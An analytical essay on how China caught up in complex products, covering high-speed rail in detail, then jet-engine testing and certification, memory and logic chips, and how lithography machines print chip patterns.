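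Landini and colleagues used a computer simulation to study catch-up that starts with home demand, as it did in wind. In the simulation, a surge in demand helped latecomers only if the government protected them from foreign competitors. China's solar companies, by contrast, first grew by competing in open foreign markets. A major technological change soon after the surge could also set the simulated latecomers back, because they had just invested in learning the old technology. Slower learners were less committed to it and could adapt more easily. In wind, the change was the move to offshore turbines, and by 2020 Chinese manufacturers had struggled to win much of that market.

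## High-speed rail: success in a complex product

High-speed rail is the main counterexample to the claim that China fails at complex product systems. China opened its first 350 km/h line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in August 2008. By the end of 2025 it had more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed line (Xinhua, *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines*, 2026). That is more than the rest of the world combined, according to *中国高铁，迎来史无前例的时刻* (2026), from the Chinese news column 马江博说趋势. The government plans to have about 60,000 kilometres by 2030 (Global Times, *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

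China's lead in high-speed rail has little to do with how it defines a high-speed line. According to Zhao, Liang and Liu (2020), in *High-Speed EMUs*, China's definition includes new lines that open at 200 km/h if trains could later run on them at 250 km/h, but it excludes upgraded older lines, which the international definition includes.

The Fuxing, a train developed in China, is better evidence of technological catch-up than the length of the country's high-speed network, because a country can build a long network and buy its trains abroad. The Fuxing has carried passengers at 350 km/h since September 2017, which made it the fastest wheeled train in commercial service, according to *How Does Successful Catch-Up Occur in Complex Products and Systems* (2022). A newer Chinese train, the CR450, has reached 453 km/h in tests.

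### How well rail fits the definition

High-speed trains are costly and engineering-intensive. In 2009 the railway ministry ordered 140 of them for 45 billion yuan, or about $47 million each, according to The Auto Channel's *China to buy bullet trains made with Kawasaki tech* (2009). Their parts also interact. A more powerful motor draws more current from the overhead wire and gives off more heat, and if it makes the train faster, the brakes must absorb more energy.

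Track and signalling fit the definition too. Engineers must design each bridge and tunnel for its own site. At 350 km/h a train covers almost 100 metres a second and needs several kilometres to stop, so the driver can't rely on seeing an obstacle in time. The signalling system must calculate each train's safe speed and send it to equipment on board. The single buyer, the ministry or its successor, China State Railway Group, is an expert and takes part in the design.

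However, China builds its trains in large numbers. It had 3,480 by September 2019, according to Qi and Zhou's *复兴号中国标准动车组* (2020). Going from one train to that total takes almost 12 doublings of output, compared with fewer than seven to reach 100, although several factories shared the work. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, there were only 19 open tenders for high-speed rail projects between 2008 and 2021, according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a report highly critical of Chinese policy. High-speed trains were therefore closer to a production-line good in China than in Europe, where manufacturers built them as occasional projects.

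### Domestic prototypes and foreign designs

Chinese firms had developed 13 types of faster train before they imported foreign designs in large numbers. The most ambitious, the China Star, reached 321.5 km/h in a test. But according to ITIF, its bearings overheated at top speed and it needed too many repairs. The ministry called its core technology immature and sidelined the train. This fits the complexity argument well, since Chinese engineers could build a very fast train before they could build one that ran reliably every day.

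In 2003 a new railway minister, Liu Zhijun, decided to buy foreign technology. The following year the ministry invited bids for 200 trains capable of 200 km/h, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *China's awkward quest for bullet train technology*. Winners had to transfer key technology, including later improvements, to Chinese manufacturers and sell the trains under a Chinese brand, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese high speed rail leapfrog development*. Canada's Bombardier, France's Alstom and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won orders. Germany's Siemens won no order at first, but in 2005 it won one for 60 trains capable of 300 km/h.

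The technology was fairly cheap. *How Does Successful Catch-Up Occur in Complex Products and Systems* gives transfer fees of about 600 million yuan for Kawasaki's design, 800 million for Siemens's and 900 million for Alstom's. Together, the fees come to about 5% of the price of the 140 trains ordered in 2009.

Alstom planned to deliver three complete trains, then six as kits for assembly in China. The remaining 51 were to be built there with 65% local content. Alstom trained more than 500 staff, handed over more than 25,000 documents and provided hundreds of hours of expert advice a month. The training and advice may have conveyed tacit knowledge that the documents could not.

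The foreign companies mostly taught manufacturing. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) reports that the contracts normally covered joint design work, blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training. The contracts left out the principles behind the designs and the supporting data, so Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why". To develop a new version of a train, they had to work out the principles themselves.

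Lin and colleagues tested whether the transfer led to further inventions. They looked at patents in railway-related technologies in cities with train factories, and compared the change after 2004 with the changes in other technologies and other cities. Patent applications rose by 42% relative to these comparisons, or by 20% after they excluded the train makers and their suppliers. The increase was larger for utility models, a Chinese type of patent for more modest improvements, than for full inventions, as one would expect if engineers were adapting designs they had recently learned to build. Railway orders were also rising quickly, so some of the train makers' additional patents may be due to new business rather than transferred knowledge, though this affects the 20% figure less because it excludes those firms.

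### Adapting the trains and replacing them

The foreign trains needed changes to suit Chinese conditions. In winter a train might leave Wuhan at more than 10°C and arrive in Harbin at −20°C or below. Between 2012 and 2014, Chinese factories developed versions for severe cold. *Windows of Opportunity in the CoPS's Catch-Up Process* (2021), a study of complex products and systems (CoPS) based partly on 16 interviews with managers and engineers, found that altering one part of an imported train could cause problems in others. Chinese engineers learned systems integration by solving these problems.

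Chinese firms also made the trains faster. In 2010 a train from the CRH380 series, which they had developed from the imported designs, reached 486 km/h in a test. The series entered service between Beijing and Shanghai the following year. Not everyone accepts that these trains were Chinese. According to Fitzpatrick's *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train* (2013), the ministry called its trains far superior to Japan's, but a few Chinese engineers admitted that they had only built on the work of others. Kawasaki's former chairman said the Chinese government had promised to use the technology only inside China.

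Buying from four suppliers had left China with 17 types of train on four incompatible platforms. A train that broke down needed another of the same type to rescue it, and repair depots had to stock parts for every type. China had made much the same mistake in the 1980s, when it bought telephone switches from seven countries, and it repeated the mistake even though a single ministry was in charge of railways.

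The Fuxing project began in 2013 to replace these types with a common Chinese standard. From July 2015 engineers ran 66 kinds of test on two trains. A year later they ran two trains past each other at 420 km/h, then spent several months on trial runs, some with simulated passengers. Qi and Zhou report that the Fuxing uses about 17% less energy per passenger than earlier trains at 350 km/h, and that trains from different factories can run coupled together.

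*Windows of Opportunity in the CoPS's Catch-Up Process* uses top speed to measure technological ability, but this is a poor measure here because a train can be fast thanks to a foreign company's design. The Fuxing's service speed of 350 km/h was also not new to China. The greater achievement was that Chinese engineers could now choose how the train's main systems worked and fitted together.

### The parts that China imported longest

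China was slowest to replace foreign traction motors (the motors that drive the wheels), brakes, gearboxes and signalling. Alstom's Chinese partners started with interior fittings and took on these harder parts last. For its first Chinese order, Bombardier made the propulsion equipment in Sweden, according to Progressive Railroading's *Bombardier-led joint venture obtains trainset order from China's Ministry of Railways* (2004). Five years later, Japanese makers of motors and brakes still stood to gain from Chinese orders, as Gasgoo's *China to buy bullet trains made with Kawasaki tech* reported.

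In 2010 foreign companies were still importing traction motors and signalling systems into China. Siemens and others supplied some core parts for the CRH380 series. A manager at a Chinese supplier said China was making all the core components of one version, the CRH380A, by 2010, so dependence on foreign parts probably varied between versions. Chinese firms developed the Fuxing's traction, braking and control systems, including the software. A Chinese state company developed CTCS-3, the system that controls trains on the high-speed network.

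This order differs from the one Lee and Yoon found in military aircraft, where latecomers learned to make parts first and systems integration last. Chinese train makers combined foreign motors, brakes and controls into new versions of a train before China could make all of those parts well. A latecomer that can buy the most difficult parts can start practising integration much earlier.

### Building the railway along with the train

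A fast train is of little use without suitable track, power supply and signals. Mei and Zhang (2021), in *Catch up of complex products and systems*, made these complementary assets central to their explanation. They followed the industry over time and found that the trains, the complementary assets and the government's involvement developed together and influenced one another. They concluded that a latecomer can give priority to the complementary assets and develop the complex product afterwards, if the government coordinates the two.

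Chinese firms completed the line from Qinhuangdao to Shenyang in June 2002. It was built for speeds of 250 km/h, but China did not yet have a reliable domestic train that could run that fast. In 2004 the government planned 12,000 kilometres of high-speed line by 2020. It raised the target to 16,000 in 2008 and 30,000 in 2016. Because of these plans, train makers could expect customers for years to come, and they could test their trains on the new lines.

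Coordination mattered because developing a 350 km/h train and building a line for it only make sense together. If separate companies owned the factory and the track, each would hesitate to invest without the other, but the ministry could decide on both.

The evidence that track should come first is weaker. The ministry ordered its foreign trains in 2004 and 2005, about three years before the first 350 km/h line opened, so China developed much of its track and trains in parallel. Mei and Zhang's evidence is also limited to a single success, which can show that a strategy is possible but not that it was necessary.

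### What made repetition possible

Because the ministry was the only Chinese buyer of high-speed trains, it could make foreign companies compete on how much technology they would hand over. The companies realized they might be training future rivals, but refusing would have protected their position only if the others had refused too. Siemens and Kawasaki feared that a competitor would take the orders if they refused, and they expected Chinese firms to need many years, perhaps decades, to become a threat.

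The ministry also directed orders so that neither of its two state-owned train makers fell far behind the other. As the market grew, nearly all the new business went to Chinese firms. Foreign companies won about 70% of a $6.3 billion market for trains, signals and other advanced equipment in 2002, but only 15–20% of a $23 billion market in 2010, according to estimates cited by ITIF. These shares are poor evidence of technological catch-up because the ministry decided who could sell.

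Japan had been running high-speed trains since 1964, and China could not gain forty years of practice in ten. Its large orders partly made up for this, because rare faults appear sooner in a larger fleet. If a fault occurs once in every 1,000 years of train operation, it will appear about once a decade in a fleet of 100 trains and about three times a year in a fleet of 3,000. Engineers with the larger fleet can find the cause, change the design and check whether the change worked before engineers with the smaller fleet have seen the fault twice.

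A large fleet helps much less with faults caused by age, because engineers cannot learn from three thousand new trains how a part will behave after 25 years of wear. The Fuxing has a design life of 30 years, and by late 2026 the oldest had been in regular service for only nine.

Chinese trains also needed only domestic approval to enter a huge market. As of 2019, CRRC, formed by the merger of the two train makers, reportedly had no high-speed train that met the European Union's technical standards. This hardly mattered for its growth, whereas an airliner maker needs foreign regulators' approval to sell in most large markets.

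A buyer with this much control could be patient but also careless. The ministry ran Alstom's trains at 250 km/h instead of the recommended 200 and neglected recommended maintenance. Technical problems followed, and the ministry reduced the speed in 2011 after Liu's removal. The network was also expensive, and more than 60% of China's high-speed rail operators lost at least $100 million each in 2018.

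### Does rail refute the complexity argument?

China mastered high-speed rail, a complex product, within about 15 years of buying the designs. This refutes the strongest form of the pessimism in early research on complex product systems, which mostly doubted latecomers' chances. It is consistent with a more moderate view that complexity makes learning slow and expensive unless a latecomer can repeat projects, test thoroughly and rely on a patient first buyer. China had all three in rail, and the China Star's troubles show how hard the task was without enough practice.

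The China Star offers a partial check on these conditions, which are easy to add after a success. It was about as complex as the trains that followed and was overseen by the same ministry, so complexity cannot explain why it failed and they succeeded. Access to proven foreign designs and the prospect of very large orders are more plausible explanations, but both arrived at almost the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The failed prototypes may also have helped by training engineers who could then understand the foreign designs.

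A comparison with China's stealth fighter suggests that foreign designs mattered a great deal to high-speed rail. The fighter also had a single state buyer that was prepared to wait, but no foreign company was willing to teach China how to build one, and development took about two decades. The comparison is rough because a stealth fighter is harder to build than a train.

Windows of opportunity explain less of this success. *Windows of Opportunity in the CoPS's Catch-Up Process* treats China's access to several foreign designs as a technology window, but no new technology had made the leading firms' experience less valuable. Those firms weakened their own position by selling what they knew. The demand from the government's building plans is a more convincing window, though the government created it itself.

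Rail may also be hard to explain with Keun Lee's theory. In 2020 Japan introduced its first completely redesigned bullet train in 13 years, which does not suggest rapid change. If patent citations confirmed that rail is a long-cycle technology, it would be one in which China caught up fairly quickly, helped by licences and training that let its firms use the leaders' older knowledge.

Learning from faults is also less dangerous with trains than with some other complex products, such as aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. The Fuxing has about 2,500 monitoring points, and its control system can slow or stop the train when they detect a problem.

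## Jet engines: slow testing, durable knowledge and certified reliability

Chinese engineers improved their trains by running thousands of them, finding faults and changing the design. They get far fewer chances to do this with jet engines, because it takes years to find out whether an engine will last. The leading makers know which parts wear out, and why, largely from engines that have flown for a long time. A newcomer has little of this knowledge and can't buy it with a production line, as China's solar companies bought much of theirs.

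### What a turbine blade has to survive

Most modern airliners use turbofans. A large fan at the front pushes most of the air around the engine's core, which produces most of the thrust. The rest of the air enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas then spins a turbine, which drives the compressor and the fan. Hotter gas generally makes an engine more efficient, so engine makers have spent decades raising the temperature.

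The turbine blades just behind the flame must withstand 1,600°C and forces of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours, according to an aviation consultant whom Kok interviewed. Pure nickel, the blades' main ingredient, melts at 1,455°C. The blades survive because cooler air flows through passages inside them and out through small holes, and because a ceramic coating blocks some of the heat. The holes along a blade's rear edge can be only 0.3 millimetres wide.

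The metal must also resist creep, which is slow stretching under load. Aakash recounts how engineers dealt with it in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, an essay on the limits of Chinese industrial policy. The alloy in the first British jet engines crept above 700°C and lasted only tens of hours. In the late 1940s a metallurgist made it much stronger by adding titanium and aluminium, and later blade alloys all build on that recipe. Engineers then added rhenium to reduce creep, found that too much made the metal brittle, and added ruthenium to correct that.

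Casting the blade is harder still. Molten metal normally starts to solidify in many places at once, forming crystals that grow until they meet, and cracks tend to follow the boundaries between them. To avoid these boundaries, manufacturers make the metal solidify from one end of the mould to the other. The growing crystals enter a narrow spiral that only one gets through, and that crystal grows to form the whole blade.

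Small disturbances can ruin a casting. Aakash puts the share of good blades at 50–70% for established manufacturers and in the low tens of per cent for a newcomer, without giving a source. At 60%, a factory casts about 1.7 blades for every good one, and at 15% almost seven. The principles of single-crystal casting are well known, but knowledge of which setting to change when the share of good blades falls is mostly tacit. Kok's consultant said that China struggles to make these alloys consistently and at scale.

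### Reaching a thrust figure and lasting for years

Engineers can measure an engine's thrust in minutes, but they need much longer to learn how it ages. Aakash puts the expected life of a turbine blade at 30,000 hours. An engine that flies eight hours a day takes just over ten years to fly that many hours.

Manufacturers shorten the wait by running harsh tests on several engines at once. GE's GE9X, a large airliner engine derived from an earlier one, went through 5,000 hours of testing and 8,000 simulated flights, according to Aakash. Testing more engines adds to the total hours but not to the hours on each engine, and even a single engine run for all 5,000 hours would have reached only a sixth of a blade's expected life.

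Fighter engines are easier in this respect. An aviation analyst told Kok that air forces use them less, maintain them more often and can accept some failures. Airlines need safe, economical engines that rarely have to be removed for maintenance. A country can therefore make a good fighter engine and still be far from making a competitive airliner engine.

### How long one round of learning takes

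Engine makers complete one round of learning when they design an engine, test it, certify it, see it through airline service and redesign it to correct the faults found there. The CJ-1000A, which the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC) is developing for the C919 airliner, shows how long this can take. Sources date the programme's launch anywhere from 2009 to 2016, so counting from the first hardware is safer.

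Engineers finished the first CJ-1000A demonstrator in December 2017 after 18 months of assembly and first ran it in May 2018, according to Wikipedia's *ACAE CJ-1000A*. Flight tests on a military transport plane began in 2023. If China certifies the engine in 2027 or 2028, that will be nine or ten years after the first run. Analysts expect airline service between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest, according to airliners.de's *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet* (2026).

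Evidence of wear takes longer to gather. The C919 made its first commercial flight in May 2023, and the first aircraft had their first deep maintenance checks about three years later, as Chen (2026) reported in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*. If the CJ-1000A follows a similar schedule, its developers will get comparable evidence between 2031 and 2033, 15 to 17 years after they began assembling the first demonstrator. They would still have to do the redesign after that.

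Experienced companies also introduce new engines slowly. According to Aakash, the American F119 fighter engine entered production in 2001, the F135 followed eight years later in 2009, and a new type with adjustable airflow is due in 2028, 19 years after the F135.

The comparison below uses rounded figures. It assumes that the leader does not improve and that each completed round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so 0.8^*n* of the gap is left after *n* rounds.

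| Product | Length of one round | Complete rounds in 20 years | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine, new maker | 15 years | 1 | 80% |
| Jet engine, experienced maker | 10 years | 2 | 64% |
| Memory chip | 4 years | 5 | 33% |
| Phone with a new model each year | 1 year | 20 | 1% |

The table exaggerates the difference, since engineers probably learn more from a new engine than from a new phone. Engine makers also begin one design before they have finished with the last, and they can test a single blade without building a whole engine. More importantly, slow testing also slows the leaders' progress, so it does not by itself stop a latecomer from catching up. But a latecomer that is one generation behind can be 10 or 15 years behind.

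A latecomer may be able to learn from other companies' worn engines. Rolls-Royce and Air China opened an overhaul plant near Beijing in December 2025. Mechanics there will see how Rolls-Royce parts age, which is useful, but this won't teach them how to cast the blades. Wong therefore seems too confident in *China Still Borrows From the West For Highest Tech*, which calls it almost certain that the plant will help China make engines of Western quality.

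### Are jet engines a long-cycle technology?

Lee measures a technology's cycle time from patent citations, so slow testing does not make jet engines long-cycle in his sense. Rosiello and Maleki did not calculate a cycle time for jet engines.

The latest blade alloys still build on a recipe from the 1940s, which suggests that jet engines have a long cycle. But engines also use digital controls and 3D-printed parts, and patents on these may cite much more recent work. Citations also miss any casting methods that companies keep secret. Jet engines are plausibly long-cycle, but the evidence is indirect. There is better evidence for slow testing and tacit knowledge, which could explain much of the delay even if the cycle is average.

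### Chinese engines in December 2026

AECC prepared several new engines, including the Tianshan, a powerful military turbofan, for the Zhuhai airshow due to open on 7 December 2026. People's Daily Online reported in Arabic on 4 December that the Tianshan has single-crystal blades and is used in advanced Chinese fighters. According to IT之家's *中国航发将携跨代装备亮相，第十六届中国航展明日开幕* (2026), AECC considers its large fighter engines to meet an advanced international standard. These descriptions come from a state newspaper and the manufacturer, and neither includes figures for how long the engines last.

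Judging by their nozzles, the aircraft rehearsing for the Zhuhai show used versions of the older WS-10 engine rather than the more powerful WS-15 intended for the J-20 (Newdick, 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). Aakash reports that the WS-15 entered production in 2023, but Newdick found it unclear how many aircraft use it. These aircraft may have the WS-10 because the new engine has problems, or because the air force considers the older one good enough.

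The CJ-1000A is much closer to certification than the larger CJ-2000, which AECC is developing for the planned C929 wide-body airliner. GBP's *COMAC C919 Global Expansion* reports that the CJ-2000 reached 35.2 tonnes of thrust on 12 January 2026. 快科技's *峰值推力35.2吨自研发动机同步研发！上海集中全力* (2026) adds that the engine has run for 3,000 hours in a chamber that simulates high altitude, but this is a user-posted item that cites no test report. Wong puts the CJ-2000 in the same thrust class as Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000 but notes that nobody has yet shown it to be as reliable or long-lived.

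| Engine | Intended aircraft | Test results | Certification or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-10 | Fighters | Latest versions reportedly reach 14.5–16 tonnes of thrust | In military service |
| WS-15 | J-20 | Prototypes reportedly reached 16 tonnes, with a goal of 18 | Extent of service unclear |
| CJ-1000A | C919 | Most Chinese certification tests complete | Uncertified, no airline service |
| CJ-2000 | C929 | Reported peak of 35.2 tonnes | Uncertified, no airline service |
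| AES100 | Helicopters and small aircraft | Completed a 60-hour endurance test on a new fuel | Chinese type and production certificates |

The AES100 is a small turboshaft, an engine that drives a rotor instead of producing thrust directly. Global Times' *China’s homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF* (2026) puts its power at about 1,000 kilowatts. The engine's certificates show that China can take a civil aircraft engine through its own approval process, but they are weak evidence that it can do the same for a large turbofan.

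The CJ-1000A's performance goals deserve some scepticism. One goal, according to 于, is to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, the C919's present engine. However, AirInsight's *CJ-1000A* (2025) describes the fan and the share of air that bypasses the core as conservative compared with the LEAP's, and Wikipedia places the CJ-1000A's technology closer to the older CFM56. Other parts of the engine could compensate for a less efficient layout, but a 7% saving would be surprising.

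### What certification can and cannot explain

An aviation regulator approves a new engine only after tests in extreme conditions, including icing, large amounts of water and bird strikes. It also checks whether the factory can make every engine to the same standard. Fitting the engine to the C919 counts as a major design change, so engineers must check the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and whether the engine works with the flight controls.

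Foreign approval takes more time. COMAC, the C919's manufacturer, first applied to the European regulator in 2019, suspended the application during the pandemic and restarted it in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). COMAC had asked the regulator to finish by 2026. European pilots were completing their test flights in July 2026, but there was still no date for approval, as Chen reported in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026). That application is for an aircraft with Western engines, so the CJ-1000A would need its own approval.

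The lack of Western certification will limit foreign sales. A Malaysia Aviation Group executive said that Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities, according to Chen's *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (2026). But the lack of Western certification can't explain the delay so far to the CJ-1000A, the Chinese engine being developed for the C919, because China's own regulator has not certified the engine either. Chinese fighter engines, which need no civil certificate, were also late.

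The need for foreign certification does not prevent China from using its home market, as it did in high-speed rail. Chinese approval would be enough for domestic flights, on which AECC could gather years of experience. COMAC has more than 1,000 orders for the C919, which uses two engines. Slow aircraft production may be a bigger obstacle. COMAC delivered only 13 C919s in 2025 according to Kok, or 15 according to ch-aviation, against an original target of 75. At 15 aircraft a year, AECC could put only 30 engines a year into service, not counting spares.

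### Late money and divided organization

China's long record of disappointment with engines partly reflects a lack of money. In 1975 it agreed to buy Rolls-Royce Spey engines and the right to produce them for about $200 million. It expected to have its own version in production within a decade, but Aakash dates large-scale production only to 2013. *Remaking Cinderella* (Cheung, 2010), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes heavy cuts in defence spending and a long decline in China's aviation industry during the 1980s and 1990s. The slow progress is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the technology is hard to master even with documents and licences.

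Estimates of later spending are poor. Aakash gives $49–72 billion for commercial engines over 30 years, but elsewhere refers to hundreds of billions for the engine industry. The blog Residual Research reports that the state aircraft group AVIC co-funded AECC with $7.5 billion in 2016. If most of the money for airliner engines came after that, China has been seriously trying to build them for about ten years rather than fifty.

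Organization also mattered. Cheung counted more than 130 large and medium-sized aviation factories and institutes, many of which duplicated one another's work and cooperated little. In 2010 China was one or two generations behind in radar and other aircraft electronics as well as in engines.

However, airframes have since advanced faster than engines. Cheung thought China unlikely to produce a latest-generation stealth fighter within a decade, but the J-20 entered service seven years later. It used Russian engines at first, and some of its newest versions still lack the engine China intended for them. The air force was the customer for both the airframe and the engine, and the state strongly supported both. Late funding and poor organization should have delayed both, so the longer delay in engines suggests they are harder to master.

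### Failure or slow progress

Aakash argues that China has "tried and failed for some fifty years" to match Western engines, but also estimates that China is about a decade behind in commercial engines and two decades behind in military ones. A reader asked whether this was failure or just the pace to expect in an industry where each improvement takes so long. The objection is a good one, because if one round of learning takes 15 years, a company ten years behind is less than one round behind.

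China has made real progress. In 2010 it depended on Russian engines for its J-10 and J-11 fighters and had not begun serial production of a high-performance turbofan. It now powers its most advanced fighter with its own engines. The CJ-1000A has also completed its first run, entered flight tests and reached the late stages of certification, although its planned entry into service has slipped from 2020 to at least 2028.

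But China's progress doesn't show that the gap is closing, because Western manufacturers are advancing too. GE Aerospace (2026) announced in May that its new adaptive engine for the US Air Force had passed a review that clears the way for assembly. Aakash describes the Soviet engine industry as consistently about a decade behind the West, and China could likewise keep improving without catching up. The consultant Richard Aboulafia told Kok that he doubts China will do better than the Soviet Union if it develops an engine entirely on its own, since other makers share technology and capital across borders.

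The CJ-1000A should provide better evidence over the next few years. If China's regulator certifies the engine by the end of 2028 and regular passenger flights follow by about 2030, that would support the view that China is partway through a long process. If the engine were still uncertified in 2031, the forecasts would have slipped yet again, and that view would be much harder to defend.

Durability is a better test than certification, and the C919 would allow an unusually fair comparison if Chinese airlines flew some with the CJ-1000A and others with the LEAP-1C. Analysts could then compare the engines' fuel use and running hours before overhaul. A first version that lasted three-quarters as long as the LEAP would be a respectable start, provided that later batches lasted longer. If airlines were still removing the Chinese engines after half as many hours as the LEAP in the late 2030s,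 it would be fair to call the CJ-1000A a failure.

Sales are harder to interpret because Chinese airlines may buy the engine for political reasons. Aboulafia distinguishes a commercially viable engine from an "emergency backup device", which suggests looking at what airlines choose when they can still get the LEAP. Orders from foreign airlines would be stronger evidence. However, weak sales would not necessarily disappoint the government. A former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, quoted by 于, said the aim was to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine.

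The CJ-2000's development time will show whether AECC is learning to develop engines faster. If the engine takes ten years or more to get from its first run to a Chinese certificate, its development will have been no faster than the CJ-1000A's. But the CJ-2000 is much larger, so even an equal time could reflect some improvement.

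## Chips and lithography machines: fast change that still favours incumbents

China's slow progress in jet engines is compatible with Lee's theory, because old knowledge still seems to matter there. Semiconductors are harder to reconcile with it. Chip technology changes quickly, and Lee recommended it to latecomers for that reason. In his 2013 paper on capability failure, he imagined South Korea or Taiwan in the mid-1980s choosing between semiconductors and medicines, and favoured semiconductors for their shorter cycle. He admitted that he was judging with hindsight.

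Two years later, Lee helped document an exception in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* (Rho, Lee and Kim, 2015), which found that China had achieved only limited success in chips, in both market share and technology.

### Short citation lags can hide long chains

Rho and colleagues argued that innovation in chips is frequent but also highly cumulative, so a newcomer must master earlier advances before it can make the next one. They also argued that standard chips sell in a single world market with no low-end niche where a newcomer could start. Rising investment costs and Western limits on technology transfer made catching up even harder.

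They also counted shortening product life cycles among the obstacles, although Lee usually treats rapid change as an advantage for latecomers. A product's life cycle differs from the age of the patents behind it, but both tend to be short when an industry changes quickly. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the shorter each generation of chips lasts, the less time a newcomer has to earn that money back.

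Patent citations can make a cumulative technology look short-cycle. Suppose every patent in a field cites patents four years older, which in turn cite patents four years older still. The average lag is four years, but a chain of eight citations goes back 32 years, and an engineer may need to understand most of the inventions in it. In another field with the same average lag, a new invention might make everything irrelevant except the patents it cites directly. Cycle time measures only the average lag, so it is the same for both fields.

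*Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea* (Lee, 2024) lists the US patent classes in which South Korea was most active, with the relative cycle time of each.

| Patent class | Relative cycle time |
|---|---|
| Processes for making semiconductor devices | 0.78 |
| Static information storage, which includes memory chips | 0.70 |
| Telecommunications | 0.77 |
| Multiplex communications, in which signals share a channel | 0.68 |

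Chips and telecom have almost the same cycle times, well below the average of 1.0. China leads the world in telecom equipment and lags in advanced chips, so cycle time cannot explain the difference between them.

### Memory chips and logic chips

Memory chips store data, while logic chips process it. Most memory chips are standard products, so a computer maker can replace one supplier's chips with another's, and suppliers compete mainly on price. Newer technology fits more data onto each wafer, which lowers the cost of making each unit of memory. If the market price is 60 cents a unit, a leader that can make a unit for 50 cents earns a profit of 10 cents, while a latecomer that spends a dollar loses 40 cents.

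Samsung's memory business survived seven years of considerable losses, which other companies in the Samsung group helped to cover. Samsung's lead over Japan's Toshiba in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, was clearer in sales than in technology. Shin (2015) found that Toshiba still seemed to have comparable development ability.

Many logic chips are designed for a particular customer or purpose. Rho and colleagues found that these custom chips had a somewhat longer technology cycle than memory and a more divided market. The Chinese companies SMIC and Huahong-NEC were moving out of memory and into foundry work, making custom chips to other companies' designs. They were therefore moving toward a longer cycle, the opposite of what would be expected if short cycles were the main attraction for latecomers. The divided market explains their choice better, because products such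 as washing machines do not need the latest chips, so a foundry several generations behind can still find customers.

These customers helped SMIC to grow, but it did not reach the frontier. *China's Innovative Enterprises at the Frontiers* (Li and Feng, 2022) describes SMIC as the world's fifth-largest pure foundry, but at least five to seven years behind the leader, Taiwan's TSMC. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts China's most advanced production at 7 nanometres (nm), a generation that TSMC began making in 2018. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. (These numbers are names for generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.) By this comparison, China was eight years behind TSMC in 2026, so there is little sign that the gap has narrowed.

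Chinese companies eventually returned to memory. YMTC makes flash memory and CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Both began in 2016 with heavy state funding, which could cover early losses much as Samsung's sister companies had done. The lack of a low-end niche therefore made entry expensive but did not prevent it.

Rho and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about China's future in chips. They expected technological catch-up to become visible as Chinese engineers gained experience, which has partly happened. They also expected the growing Chinese market to encourage foreign governments to relax their limits on technology transfer, but those governments tightened them.

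### Why telecom equipment went differently

*Related yet diverging sectoral systems* (Yu, Malerba and colleagues, 2017) compares China's chip and telecom equipment industries between 1978 and 2012. The two started from a similar position, and chip makers supply telecom equipment makers, but only telecom equipment became globally competitive. The paper attributes this to differences in knowledge and technology, in companies and their networks, and in institutions. These categories cover most of the ways two industries can differ, so they are more useful for organizing the comparison than for explaining the result.

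A more specific explanation is that memory makers lacked a neglected low-end market. Huawei could start by selling in small towns that its foreign rivals ignored, but a memory maker had no similar place to begin. Huawei could also buy foreign chips for its equipment, so its success did not automatically create much demand for Chinese ones.

Li and Feng instead attribute the success of both Huawei and SMIC to factors inside the companies, namely sustained investment, learning throughout the organization, and managers free to make their own decisions. These factors may well explain why the two companies did better than other Chinese ones, but they explain less well why Huawei leads its industry and SMIC does not, since both had them.

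### How a lithography machine prints a pattern

To reach the frontier, a chipmaker also needs the right machines, above all lithography machines, which print the pattern for each of a chip's dozens of layers.

First, a separate machine coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. In the lithography machine, a light source illuminates a photomask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and project it onto the resist. The machine prints one small area of the wafer, then moves to the next.

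The wafer sits on a platform called the stage, which has to move quickly but keep its position to within a few nanometres, or the pattern will blur. Before each exposure, alignment sensors find marks left by earlier layers so that the new pattern lines up with them. After exposure, a liquid developer washes away part of the resist, and other machines cut into the uncovered material or add to it.

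Immersion machines use glass lenses to focus deep ultraviolet (DUV) laser light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and glass and air both absorb it, so EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum. To make the light, ASML's machines fire a powerful laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Even very good mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After ten mirrors, about 3% of the light is left (0.7^10), so the source has to be extremely bright.

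### The smallest feature a machine can print

The fineness of the pattern depends mainly on the wavelength and the optics:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises that limit. The factor *k*₁ covers the rest of the process, including the mask, the resist and the angle of the light. For regularly spaced lines printed in one exposure, it cannot fall below 0.25.

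The table uses a *k*₁ of 0.3 for every machine. "Smallest feature" here means half the distance from one line to the next.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
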